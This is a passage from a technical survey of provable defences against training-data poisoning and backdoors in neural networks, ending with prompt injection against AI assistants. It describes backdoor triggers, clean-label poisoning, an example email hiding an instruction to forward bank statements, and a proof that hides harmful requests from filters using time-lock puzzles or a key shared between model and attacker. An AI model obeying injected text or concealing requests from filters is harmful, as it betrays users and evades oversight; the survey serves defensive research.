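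The usual way to train a neural network privately is called DP-SGD. In ordinary training, the computer takes a batch of examples and calculates a gradient for each, which is the change to the parameters that would fit that example better. It then moves the parameters in the average direction. One strange example with an enormous gradient can outweigh all the others. As Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, explain, the private version adds two steps:

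1. Clip each gradient, so that any gradient longer than a limit C shrinks to length C.
2. Add random noise to the batch's total. The noise has a standard deviation of C × σ, where σ is a number the developer chooses.

After clipping, one example can shift the total by at most C, and the noise makes a shift of that size hard to distinguish from chance. An example can affect the model each time it appears in a batch, so the developer must add up the possible effects over the whole training run to find ε and δ.

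This guarantee also covers backdoors, because S can be the set of models that write gibberish after a certain phrase. It still holds after fine-tuning on clean data, since further training without the poisoned example can't make the model more dependent on that example.

### From one poisoned example to several

To extend the guarantee to k poisoned examples, imagine changing the dataset one example at a time. Each change multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, so k changes multiply it by at most

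e^ε × e^ε × … × e^ε = e^(kε)

The allowance δ also grows, to δ × (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1). The table leaves out δ and shows the limit for an outcome that clean training would produce once in a million runs.

| Poisoned examples | Highest possible probability, ε = 2 | Highest possible probability, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0007% | 0.0001% |
| 3 | 0.04% | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 2.2% | 0.0002% |
| 6 | 16% | 0.0002% |
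| 7 | no limit | 0.0002% |
| 100 | no limit | 2.2% |

With ε = 2 and seven examples, the formula gives about 120%, which rules nothing out.

In *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) used this argument to calculate the minimum number of examples an attacker must change. They measured an attack by how far the trained model is, on average, from what the attacker wants. To reduce this distance by a factor of τ, the attacker must change at least (ln τ)/ε examples. For a tenfold reduction, the guaranteed minimum is 24 examples if ε is 0.1, but only two if ε is 2.

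Ma and colleagues also attacked small private models, and the attacks worked when they altered enough data. One model used 11 chemical measurements to predict the quality of 1,598 red wines, with ε = 1. Altering the data for 100 wines was enough to make the model substantially overrate a bad one. On an artificial dataset of 317 points with ε = 0.1, altering ten points had little effect. The attacks always did less damage than the proof allowed, and Ma and colleagues could not say whether the proven bound was too loose or their attacks were too weak.

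Part of the pessimism comes from applying the guarantee for one example repeatedly, multiplying by e^ε each time. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) instead analyses DP-SGD with several poisoned examples directly. For a budget of R changes, it checks each of the R + 1 ways to divide them between additions and removals. The resulting certificates are the best possible using only the privacy properties of the training. The paper also identifies a mistake in an earlier analysis, which ignored that several poisoned examples can push the same update in the same direction.

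These certificates apply to the most common answer from many separately trained models. Suppose 99% of training runs produce a filter that marks an email as spam, and ε is 1. By the simple formula, three poisoned training emails can raise the share of wrong answers from 1% to at most 20%, so "spam" remains the most common answer. Four could raise it to 55%, so the certificate covers only three. Training many models is feasible for MNIST and CIFAR-10, which the paper used, but not for a large language model.

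For a developer who trains a single model, the certificate only limits the chance of a bad outcome. Calculating that limit requires knowing how often clean training would produce the same outcome, and nobody can train a language model a million times to measure this.

### VaultGemma

The largest model covered here, Google's VaultGemma, was trained with differential privacy from the start. It has one billion parameters and was trained on the same 13 trillion tokens as the largest Gemma 2 model. According to *VaultGemma* (2025), ε is at most 2 and δ at most 1.1 × 10^−10, so the middle column of the table applies, and δ adds practically nothing to its values.

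Each example in this guarantee is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 770 words. The 250 documents in the gibberish attack would fill about 410 such sequences. To keep the probability of a one-in-a-million outcome below 2% after 410 poisoned sequences, the simple formula would require an ε of about 0.024, roughly one-eightieth of VaultGemma's.

A single web page could account for all the poisoned examples the guarantee covers, because each copy of a page in the training data counts separately. Google's team sampled documents from better sources more often, up to seven times, though for most sources the number was below three.

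Replacing a clean sequence also uses more of an attacker's budget than adding one. The privacy calculation compares the dataset with a version in which one sequence is blank, so a replacement counts as two changes, first from clean to blank and then from blank to poisoned. Two replacements could raise the probability of the one-in-a-million outcome to 0.3%, and three could raise it to 16%.

The guarantee also starts only after the team had joined and cut documents into sequences. If adding one poisoned page shifted the boundaries of every later sequence, it would change far more than one or two sequences. To protect against poisoning, a developer would have to prevent this, much as Levine and Feizi did by using a hash to assign examples to shards. The tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, was not private either.

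Within those limits, nobody has to confirm that any particular sequence is trustworthy. However, the resulting model performs much worse on three standard tests.

| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion, not private | GPT-2, 1.5 billion, not private |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions (ARC-Easy) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
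| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

GPT-2 dates from 2019. Gemma 3 is a newer design than VaultGemma, so privacy may not explain the whole gap. But one would expect a low trivia score from a method that limits what a model can learn from a few documents.

Private training also took a very large amount of data and computing power. The noise does not grow with the batch, so its relative effect is smaller in a larger batch. The team therefore used about 518,000 sequences for each of 100,000 updates, for a total of 53 trillion tokens, or about four passes over the dataset. By the usual rules of thumb, the same computation could have trained an ordinary model with about 50 billion parameters.

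In a test for memorised training data, VaultGemma was given the first 50 tokens of each of about a million training passages. It never reproduced the next 50, even approximately, whereas every other Gemma model in the comparison sometimes did. This is good evidence that single sequences had little influence, but weaker evidence that the model resists poisoning, because an attacker would repeat the same message in hundreds of sequences.

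Less noise would make a better model, but Ertan and van Dijk proved that there is a limit to how far a developer can reduce it. For one pass over shuffled data with M updates, strong privacy requires

σ ≥ 1 / √(2 ln M)

For 100,000 updates, the threshold for the noise σ is about 0.21. With less noise, an observer could tell whether a given example was in the data with false positive and false negative rates of at most about 27% each. A trillion updates would lower the threshold only to 0.13. VaultGemma was trained with a σ of 0.61.

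The proof assumes that the observer sees every noisy update. Someone who plants a poisoned web page normally sees at most the finished model, so protecting against poisoning might take less noise than protecting privacy, though showing this would require a different proof.

A developer could instead use private training only for fine-tuning, where the datasets are smaller. As with voting, the guarantee would then not cover any backdoor from pretraining.

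### The worst case for a simple classifier

Differential privacy limits the influence of every possible example on every possible dataset. A developer can instead try to calculate the worst case for one particular dataset and training method. Steinhardt and colleagues did this for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. They first discarded points too far from the average of their class, so an attacker has to place poisoned points close enough to that average to be kept.

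Their bound relies on comparing the trained classifier with another classifier, which I'll call the reference.

 The reference can be any classifier of the same kind. Training picks the classifier with the lowest total loss, a measure of how badly it fits the data, so the trained classifier's total loss on the poisoned data can't exceed the reference's. Losses are never negative, so its loss on the clean part can't exceed that total either:

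clean loss after poisoning ≤ reference's clean loss + a × reference's loss on the worst allowed point

Here a is the amount of poison as a share of the clean data. Every reference gives a valid bound, and the algorithm searches for the lowest. It repeatedly finds the allowed point that the current reference fits worst, then adjusts the reference to fit that point better. The points it finds make up a real attack. If that attack does almost as much damage as the bound allows, the bound is close to the worst damage any allowed attack could do.

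The two were nearly equal on the image tasks where error stayed at or below 4% with 30% poison. One task used 13,007 images of the digits 1 and 7, and the other used 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish, each described by 2,048 numbers from an existing neural network.

Text was much harder to protect. On the IMDB film reviews, an attack with 3% poison raised the test error from 12% to 23%, even though the filter used the true average of each class. These figures come from an attack that Steinhardt and colleagues found, so they show that the defence failed but don't certify a limit on the damage. The calculated bound was far higher. The reviews contain 89,527 different words, most of them irrelevant to whether a review is favourable, so an attacker can do a lot of damage with examples that stay close to the average.

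The bound limits the loss on the training data, and only approximately limits errors on new data. It is calculated from the clean dataset, so it can test a defence in advance but can't certify a dataset that may already contain poison. It also assumes that the filter knows the true averages. When the filter has to estimate them from poisoned data, the attacker can shift the estimates towards the poison and get more harmful points past the filter. The two image tasks still appeared safe in this case with up to 5% poison, but part of the mathematical argument no longer held.

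### Following every value a parameter could reach

Steinhardt and colleagues' argument requires a model whose training reliably finds the lowest loss, which rules out neural networks. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* instead computes a lower and an upper bound on each parameter at every training step. Any attack within the budget leaves the parameter between these bounds.

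Suppose a spam filter has a single parameter with the value 2. The developer trains on batches of 100 emails, clips each email's gradient to between −1 and 1, and moves the parameter by a tenth of the average gradient. An attacker who replaces one email in a batch can change the average by at most 0.02, which changes the parameter by at most 0.002. If the clean batch would have moved the parameter to 1.95, the poisoned batch must move it to between 1.948 and 1.952.

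In the next batch, even the clean emails have uncertain gradients, because the gradients depend on a parameter that could be anywhere in that interval. The new limits have to allow for this uncertainty as well as for another poisoned email. After 1,000 updates, the direct effect of the poisoned emails alone could have moved the parameter by 2 in either direction, as much as its original value.

The intervals are looser still when a model has several parameters. For example, an attacker might be able to raise two parameters together or lower them together, but not raise one while lowering the other. Separate intervals for each parameter include these impossible combinations, so the certificate has to hold for them too. The method also picks the most damaging poisoned examples separately for each parameter, although a real attacker has to use the same ones for all. Each extra layer of a network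 compounds these errors.

After training, the developer checks whether an email gets the same verdict for every combination of parameters within the intervals. If so, the verdict is certified. The same intervals work for any number of emails, and calculating them usually takes less than twice as long as ordinary training. The developer doesn't have to change the training itself unless the attacker can insert arbitrary examples, which requires clipping the gradients.

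The budget counts poisoned examples per batch, which explains some of the large figures in the experiments. In one experiment, the researchers took a small network that classified retinal scans as normal or abnormal and fine-tuned its final layers to recognise another disease. Each batch had 6,000 scans, half of them showing that disease. The certified accuracy stayed above the original network's accuracy until the attacker could change about 600 labels per batch. The researchers assumed that the original training data was clean.

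The largest network they tested was PilotNet, which predicts steering angles from images of the road. They certified only the fine-tuning of its last few layers on one video, against an attacker who could slightly alter up to 300 recorded angles per batch. On MNIST, with an attacker who could only change labels, the method never did better than a vote of 3,000 models, though it needed only one. *Abstract Gradient Training* suggests combining the two approaches. Intervals could supply the proofs about single models that would enlarge a vote's certificate.

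### Exact answers for very small models

An interval method is sound, meaning that every certificate it gives is true, but it isn't complete, because it can fail to certify safe predictions. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, from February 2026, describes the first method for ordinary gradient-based training that is both sound and complete.

The method expresses the attack, every training update and the final test as one optimisation problem. Some of the unknowns are yes-or-no choices, such as whether the attacker changed a particular example, and others are ordinary numbers, such as the parameters after each update. A solver divides the possible attacks into groups and calculates a limit on the damage each group could do. It discards any group that can't do more damage than the worst attack found so far, and keeps dividing the rest until none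 are left. The worst attack it has found is then the worst possible. If the solver runs out of time, the highest limit among the remaining groups is still a valid certificate, but it may be higher than the damage an attack could actually do.

The researchers solved problems with only one layer of parameters, on three datasets:

| Dataset | Training examples | Inputs to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Iris (flowers of two species) | 80 | 4 |
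| Halfmoons (artificial points in two classes) | 100 | 9 |
| Diabetes (progression of the disease) | 320 | 10 |

On Halfmoons, the solver could prove within an hour which attack was worst only if the attacker changed fewer than six labels. There are about 75 million ways to choose five labels out of 100, and 1.2 billion to choose six. On Diabetes, the attacker could alter 50 of the 320 recorded outcomes, and the worst attack kept the model's parameters from stabilizing.

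Existing incomplete methods certified 0% accuracy in all of these classification experiments. Some of the models were fairly robust, so the intervals missed nearly all of the protection. The exact method is useful for measuring how much protection the intervals miss, but it is far from able to handle a language model.

Both methods assume a fixed random seed and a fixed order of examples, with each poisoned example in the same position as the one it replaces. An inserted web page that pushed later pages into different batches would break that assumption.

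### Attackers who watch the model learn

Some models keep learning after release, for instance from users' ratings of their answers. An attacker can then watch how the model responds and choose the next poisoned data based on what they see. Interval and exact certificates cover such an attacker during a training run of fixed length, because they account for any poison within the attacker's budget at each step. But if the model keeps learning indefinitely, intervals that widen with every update eventually become too wide to be useful.

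Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, found a bound that doesn't grow with time. In their threat model, each new example comes from the attacker with a fixed probability, such as 1%, and otherwise from a clean distribution that doesn't change. The attacker knows everything that has happened so far.

The proof gives every possible state of the model a score, λ, which can be thought of as damage stored up for later. Let θ be the current parameters and θ′ the parameters after the next update. The developer looks for a score and a number c such that

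loss(θ) + average of λ(θ′) − λ(θ) ≤ c

for every θ and every example the attacker is allowed to send. In other words, the damage done now plus the expected increase in stored damage never exceeds c. Over a long series of updates, the increases and decreases in λ cancel out, so the average loss can't exceed c, however cleverly the attacker adapts. The loss at a particular moment can still be higher.

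Finding a good score is difficult, but Bose and colleagues did so for estimating an average and for training a linear classifier that gives yes-or-no answers. They then used the bound to choose how much noise or regularisation (a penalty on large parameters) to add, balancing accuracy on clean data against the worst case. To do this, the developer needs to know the distribution of clean data, or at least have examples of similar distributions. ServiceNow's *Certifying robustness against dynamic data poisoning* describes a test in which the researchers tuned the defence on ten of 50 bell-curve distributions. Under attack, the defence then estimated averages much more accurately than undefended learning did. ServiceNow, where one of the researchers works, expects the approach to help protect the reward models that guide reinforcement learning, but the published certificates don't extend to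 such neural networks.

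## Certificates from random noise added to inputs or labels

In private training, noise makes it hard to tell whether any one example was in the dataset. Noise added to an input can similarly mask a small change to it, which protects a trained model against adversarial examples. Researchers have since applied this idea to training data.

### Randomised smoothing

The standard version comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. To classify a photograph, the system makes many copies, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the commonest answer. Earlier researchers had proved guarantees for this method, but their certified radii were smaller than necessary. Cohen and colleagues proved that no change to the photograph smaller than R can alter the answer, where

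R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. p_A is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer, and p_B is the probability that it gets the runner-up. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a fraction p of the bell curve lies, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28.

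Suppose σ is 0.5, and the classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies "stop sign" and 10% "speed limit". Then R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the photograph, and altering the photograph moves the whole cloud. The bound comes from the worst case, in which all the misclassified copies lie beyond a flat boundary on one side and the attacker moves the cloud straight towards it. Since 10% of the copies start beyond the boundary, it must be 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.64, from the centre. Moving the cloud by 0.3 would put about 25% of the copies on the wrong side. "Stop sign" loses its majority only when the centre reaches the boundary, after a move of 0.64.

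The proof does not depend on how the classifier works, so it applies to networks of any size or design. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the two probabilities alone are not enough to certify a larger radius.

Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. On the usual scale of 255 brightness levels, a radius of 0.64 covers a change of 163 levels to one value, 16 levels to each of 100 values, or 5 levels to each of 1,000. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and a change spread evenly over all of them would have to be less than half a level each to stay within this radius.

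In practice the system receives only the altered photograph. As with poisoned datasets, the guarantee is symmetric, so a certificate for the altered photograph also covers the original if the change was smaller than the radius.

### Accuracy and cost

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large neural network, so the system estimates it. Cohen and colleagues classified 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which left at most a 0.1% chance that a given certificate was wrong. This took 110 seconds for each ImageNet photograph, and *RRISE* (2026) puts the time needed to certify 50,000 of them at over 1,500 hours on a graphics card.

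Giving an answer without a certificate is much faster. With 100 copies, an answer took 0.15 seconds, though the system declined to answer 12% of the time because the vote was too close. An attacker can exploit this by altering an image, even within the certified radius, until the top two answers are almost tied.

In 2019, the certified accuracy on ImageNet was 49% at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. Certifying a larger radius requires more noise, which makes the images harder to recognise. Without any attack, the classifier used at radius 0.5 was 67% accurate and the one used at 3.0 was 44% accurate.

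Those figures are now out of date, because developers no longer have to train a classifier to recognise noisy images. They can first remove the noise with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator trained by cleaning up noisy pictures. This method, which *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes as the state of the art, lets developers use much better classifiers, such as the one in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), which gets 88.6% of clean ImageNet photographs right. Denoising works less well at larger radii, where the diffusion model can misestimate the noise and produce images unlike those the classifier was trained on. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), training the classifier to handle such images raised certified accuracy on MNIST's handwritten digits from 89.8% to 92.0% at a radius of 1.25.

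Other recent work tries to classify fewer copies. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation and reports producing certificates almost ten times as fast. On CIFAR-10's small photographs, its certified accuracy was 86.1% at a radius of 0.5 and 81.0% at 3.0, compared with 69.8% and 29.2% for an earlier method with the same type of noise. (These radii add up the sizes of the changes to all the values without squaring them, so they are not comparable with those of Cohen and colleagues.) However, the calculation treats the network as approximately linear near each image, so these accuracies are guaranteed only if the proof also limits the error of that approximation.

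*RRISE* instead trains a second network to predict the classifier's votes on the noisy copies, and corrects its predictions using a set of calibration images. Such corrections normally assume that new images come from the same source as the calibration images, which is doubtful for an image an attacker has altered.

### Limits in high dimensions

Small changes to every pixel add up to a large Euclidean distance when an image has many pixels. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, changing every value by 8/255 moves a CIFAR-10 photograph, which has 3,072 values, by about 1.7. The same change moves a larger ImageNet photograph by about 12.2.

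With 100,000 noisy copies, the certified radius can't exceed about 4σ, even if the classifier gives every copy the same label. Covering a distance of 12.2 would therefore require a σ of about 3, which is three times the range from black to white. No classifier could recognise a photograph under that much noise. Ten times as many copies would raise the limit by only about 0.5σ.

Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate more noise. Shrinking a photograph from 224 by 224 pixels to 56 by 56 averages each block of 16 pixels, which cuts the noise to a quarter. A classifier that works on the small version could withstand four times as much noise in the large one, and its certified radius would grow by the same factor. But changing every pixel by one level also moves the large image four times as far as the small one. Higher resolution therefore helps against an attacker who can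 alter a fixed number of pixels, but not against one who can alter them all.

### Verifying a trained network directly

Smoothing takes a vote over a classifier's outputs without using its parameters. Verification software uses the parameters to calculate how much the outputs can change. It starts with the range of values each pixel could take and calculates the possible range of every value in the first layer, then the next, and so on to the output. If the lowest possible score for "stop sign" is higher than the highest possible score for any other label, no permitted change to the image can alter the answer.

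As with interval bounds on training, the ranges become looser with each layer, so this bound propagation often fails to prove claims that are true. The software then splits the problem into cases, such as whether a certain artificial neuron is on or off, and calculates tighter ranges for each. The resulting proof has no built-in chance of error, but the number of cases can grow very quickly.

Developers of these tools hold an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools on 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 within the time limits, finding 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, a newcomer that two researchers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108. α,β-CROWN also won the year before,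 according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

The entrants chose problems that their tools had some hope of solving, so these scores don't mean that verification works on 94% of networks in general. The largest network, an image classifier called VGG-16 with 138 million parameters, appeared in only 18 problems, some of which let the attacker change a single pixel. One set of problems covered vision transformers, which share their basic design with large language models. Their proposers had shrunk them to at most 76,000 parameters and two or three layers to make them easier to verify. Another set, on image generators, had networks of up to 68 million parameters, including transformers, but let only five input values vary. None of these sizes had changed since 2025.

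The competition report also gives certified accuracy for recent networks trained to be easy to certify. TinyImageNet contains 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes. The last column shows the share of images on which α,β-CROWN reached no result within 1,000 seconds.

| Images | Permitted change to every value | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 levels | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
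| CIFAR-10 | 8 levels | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 level | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

A wider network for the first of these tasks was more accurate, at 85.4%, but its certified accuracy was only 60.3%. The verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of the images, some of which may be safe.

Verification software can also have bugs. The organisers counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples from NeuralSAT, the tool in fourth place, and one from the winner. Ladner and colleagues want tools to eventually output a proof with each positive verdict, presumably so that other software can check it.

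### Noise on training labels

Smoothing works for any procedure that turns an input into an answer. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, treated the whole training process as that procedure and the training labels as its input. They assumed an attacker who knows everything about the system and can change up to r labels, choosing a different set for each test image, but can't alter the images themselves.

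In principle, the developer flips each training label at random with probability q, trains a classifier, and repeats this many times. The commonest prediction for a test image wins. If it has probability p, then with two classes it is certified for

r ≤ ln(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) × ln(q / (1 − q)))

changed labels. If q is 0.4 and p is 0.99, the certificate covers 19. So much noise usually ruins the classifier, and with less noise p has to be extremely close to 1. When q is 0.0001, a certificate for 23 changed labels requires the other answer to have a probability of no more than about one in 10^184.

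No amount of sampling could confirm odds like that, so Rosenfeld and colleagues used a simple linear classifier on top of fixed image features. Its score is a weighted sum of the training labels, which let them calculate a bound on p directly, without training runs on random labels. The certificates therefore have no chance of error from sampling.

They tested this on 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish. For more than 99% of the test images, changing at most 23 labels was enough to make an undefended classifier get that image wrong. With q at 0.0001, the defended classifier had a certified accuracy of 81.3% against 23 changed labels. An attacker would have to change more than 5% of the labels to reduce this below 50%. The features came from a network trained on other ImageNet photographs, which the researchers assumed to be clean.

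On CIFAR-10, adding noise to the labels certified half of the test images against changes to 175 of the 50,000 training labels. Levine and Feizi got more protection by splitting the labels among 1,000 models and taking a vote, which certified half of the test images against 392 changed labels.

### Noise on training inputs

A backdoor attacker needs to change images as well as labels. Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, consider one whose trigger is a small pattern. The developer makes many versions of the training set, each with different random noise on every image, and trains a model on each. The vote of these models is certified if

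√(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + … + ‖δᵣ‖²) < R

where ‖δᵢ‖ is the size of the pattern in the i-th poisoned image. The certificate guarantees that the test image, pattern included, gets the same answer as it would if the training images had contained no patterns. As the formula defines the comparison, the false labels seem to remain in both training sets, so harm from the labels alone is not ruled out.

The radius has to cover the changes to all the poisoned images together. Changing one pixel value from black to white is a change of size 1, and doing the same in each of 250 images gives a combined size of about 16. A faint pattern in a few images is therefore much easier to certify against than a visible one in many. Weber and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a small subset of ImageNet. They list two limitations: the method is restricted to small patterns, and training many models takes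 a lot of computation. For nearest-neighbour classifiers, which classify an input using the labels of the most similar training examples, they found an exact calculation that avoids the repeated training.

In a clean-label attack, the attacker leaves the labels correct but makes invisible changes to a few training images so that the model misclassifies one particular test image. For instance, the attacker might alter pictures of frogs until a network's internal representations of them are close to its representation of a certain picture of a dog. A model fine-tuned on those pictures then learns to classify that dog as a frog, and a person checking the labels would find nothing wrong.

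In *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024) add noise to every training image, remove it with a ready-made diffusion model, and train on the result. Training many models this way, each with fresh noise, and having them vote gives a certificate. They trained 10,000 models on CIFAR-10 at 15 seconds each, a total of 1.7 days on one graphics processor. Accuracy on clean images fell from 92% with little noise to 58% with a lot.

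The certificate again covers the combined change to the whole dataset. Suppose an attacker changes every pixel value by 8 levels in 500 of the 50,000 images. The combined distance is about 39. With 10,000 models and the usual 0.1% chance of error, the certified radius can't exceed about 3.2σ. Since σ was at most 1 in the researchers' attack tests, they could certify a radius of at most about 3.2, far too small to cover this attack.

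The measured protection was much stronger than the proof guaranteed. When the attacker knew the pretrained network that the developer would fine-tune, two attacks succeeded 99% and 100% of the time without the defence. With σ at 0.1, they succeeded 0% and 4% of the time, and accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. This often took only one training run, whereas a certificate needs thousands. For models trained from scratch, attack success rates fell to between 2% and 16%. These results cover only the seven attacks that Hong and colleagues tried.

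### Changes that distance does not capture

The main objection to all these certificates is that real attackers don't have to stay within a small distance of the original input. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees changes thousands of pixel values, although a person sees the same object. Brightening every value in an ImageNet photograph by 5 levels moves it a distance of about 7.6, more than twice the largest radius in the 2019 results. A sticker on a road sign can change the picture by even more, and rewording an email doesn't involve pixels.

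Certificates against small changes are worth having for two reasons, although they don't cover rotations or stickers. Some attackers have to keep their changes small, such as a clean-label attacker whose images must look normal. A model that fails under tiny changes is also unlikely to withstand larger ones.

A better approach is to prove robustness to the other kinds of change as well, such as camera movement. In the MetaRoom problems in the 2026 competition, a network identifies an object in a room, and the tools have to prove that its answer stays the same for every camera position within a tiny range. The range might be a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or backwards, or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. Even these movements affect many pixels at once. In the problems, each pixel can vary separately between its lowest and highest value, so the proof has to cover many pictures that no camera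 could take.

Another set of problems involves slanted handwriting. A generative network produces slanted versions of a digit, and the tools verify that network and the classifier together. The proof covers every version the generator can produce within a stated range. Whether the proof also covers real slanted handwriting depends on how well the generator imitates it.

For text, a developer could list the acceptable substitutes for each word and prove that no combination changes the model's output. With five substitutes for each word, a 20-word sentence has about 4 × 10^15 versions, but bound propagation can cover them all by calculating with ranges that include every substitute. Ladner and colleagues cite research on certifying word substitutions going back to 2019, with film reviews as the most common test in work on verifying text classifiers. Rosenfeld and colleagues describe a version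 of smoothing for data made up of separate symbols, such as words. It replaces symbols at random and certifies the answer against a certain number of changes. Replacing many words would destroy a sentence's meaning, so the certificates for text can probably cover only a few changed words.

The competition's safeNLP problems go beyond single words. The researchers took sentences from two collections, questions about whether the user is talking to a robot and medical queries. They varied each sentence by changing characters and words and by having a language model rephrase it. Another language model then turned each version into a list of 30 numbers, and the researchers drew the smallest box that contained all the versions of a sentence. The tools had to prove that a small classifier, with about 4,000 parameters, gives the same answer everywhere in the box.

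Such a proof covers infinitely many points in the box, most of which correspond to no sentence anyone has written. But a new rewording may fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that turns text into numbers. That model is far larger than the classifier and processes an attacker's text first.

Each of these certificates covers variations on a particular input. An image that an attacker makes from scratch has no original to measure changes from. The same is true of a prompt injection, since the attacker can write any instructions and the model should ignore them, however different they are from anything the developer has tested.

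## Guarantees for systems that read untrusted text

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to find the latest email from a caterer and send the quoted price to a colleague, Maria. The email also contains a hidden line telling the assistant to forward the user's bank statements to a stranger. The assistant should ignore that line, but nobody knows how to prove that a language model always will. Developers have had more success building the system around the model so that certain actions are impossible whatever the email contains.

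### Why the model itself is hard to certify

Databases used to have a similar weakness, called SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form could run as a database command. Developers fixed it by sending the command and the text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, explains that this fix doesn't work for language models because they only predict the next token from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, add that software can use SQL's grammar to tell a command from a value, but English has no such grammar.

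Telling the model to ignore every instruction in an email wouldn't work either, because a user may want the assistant to read an email and add a meeting to a calendar if the email requests one.

There is also no useful way to measure the distance between emails, which a certified radius requires. A fraudulent email may differ from an honest one only in an account number, while two honest emails may share few words. A certified radius wide enough to cover all the hostile emails would also cover honest ones that should change what the assistant does.

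The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), where David C is a technical director, published that article in December 2025. The article concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection the way they can eliminate SQL injection. It advises them to assume that outsiders can misdirect the model, to limit its actions with safeguards that don't depend on a language model, and to be wary of products advertised as stopping prompt injection. Later that month, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compared prompt injection to online scams and called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

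Later evidence gives little reason to revise those statements. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) cites large-scale tests in which adaptive attackers had some success against every leading model. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) reviews earlier tests and reports that defences that looked strong against a fixed list of attacks have mostly failed once attackers adapted to them.

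Attackers are also more likely to succeed if they can try repeatedly. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model. In tests on coding tasks, injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. A low success rate per attempt reduces the number of incidents, but it doesn't guarantee protection against an attacker who keeps trying.

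### What a filter can and cannot recognise

Developers often put a separate filter in front of a model to reject harmful prompts. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that an efficient filter does not always exist. Given any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, the paper shows how to construct a model and a source of prompts that make that model produce harmful output. No filter much faster than the model can tell these harmful prompts from the innocent ones.

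The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, meaning puzzles that are quick to create but slow to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. For example, starting with 2 and squaring ten times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77 at each step, gives 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can skip most of the squarings by using those factors to work out that 2 to the power of 1,024, the result of ten squarings, leaves the same remainder as 2 to the power of 4. A real puzzle uses a number hundreds of digits long and far more squarings. Cryptographers believe that nobody can skip the steps without knowing the factors.

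In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request and locks the key in a puzzle that the filter doesn't have time to solve. The result is a string of digits that looks random. Text generators choose their words partly at random, so the attacker can use these digits in place of the random choices to produce an innocent-looking prompt. The model recovers the digits from the words, solves the puzzle and carries out the request. Without the solution, the filter can't distinguish the prompt from an ordinary one.

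Ball and colleagues acknowledge that this model may behave in a contrived way. The theorem rules out a recipe for producing a fast, reliable filter for every possible model, but it doesn't show that any existing model lacks a good filter. A filter with as much computing time as the model could solve the puzzle, although the developer would then have to trust the filter as well. The theorem also assumes that the filter's designer can query the model but not study its parameters, so it doesn't apply to a designer who can study them.

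Two stronger versions of the theorem involve a model that cooperates with the attacker. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, no efficient filter can recognise the harmful prompts, even one that runs for longer than the model. This result needs only the weaker assumption that one-way functions exist. A dishonest company that trains models for others could in principle build in such a key.

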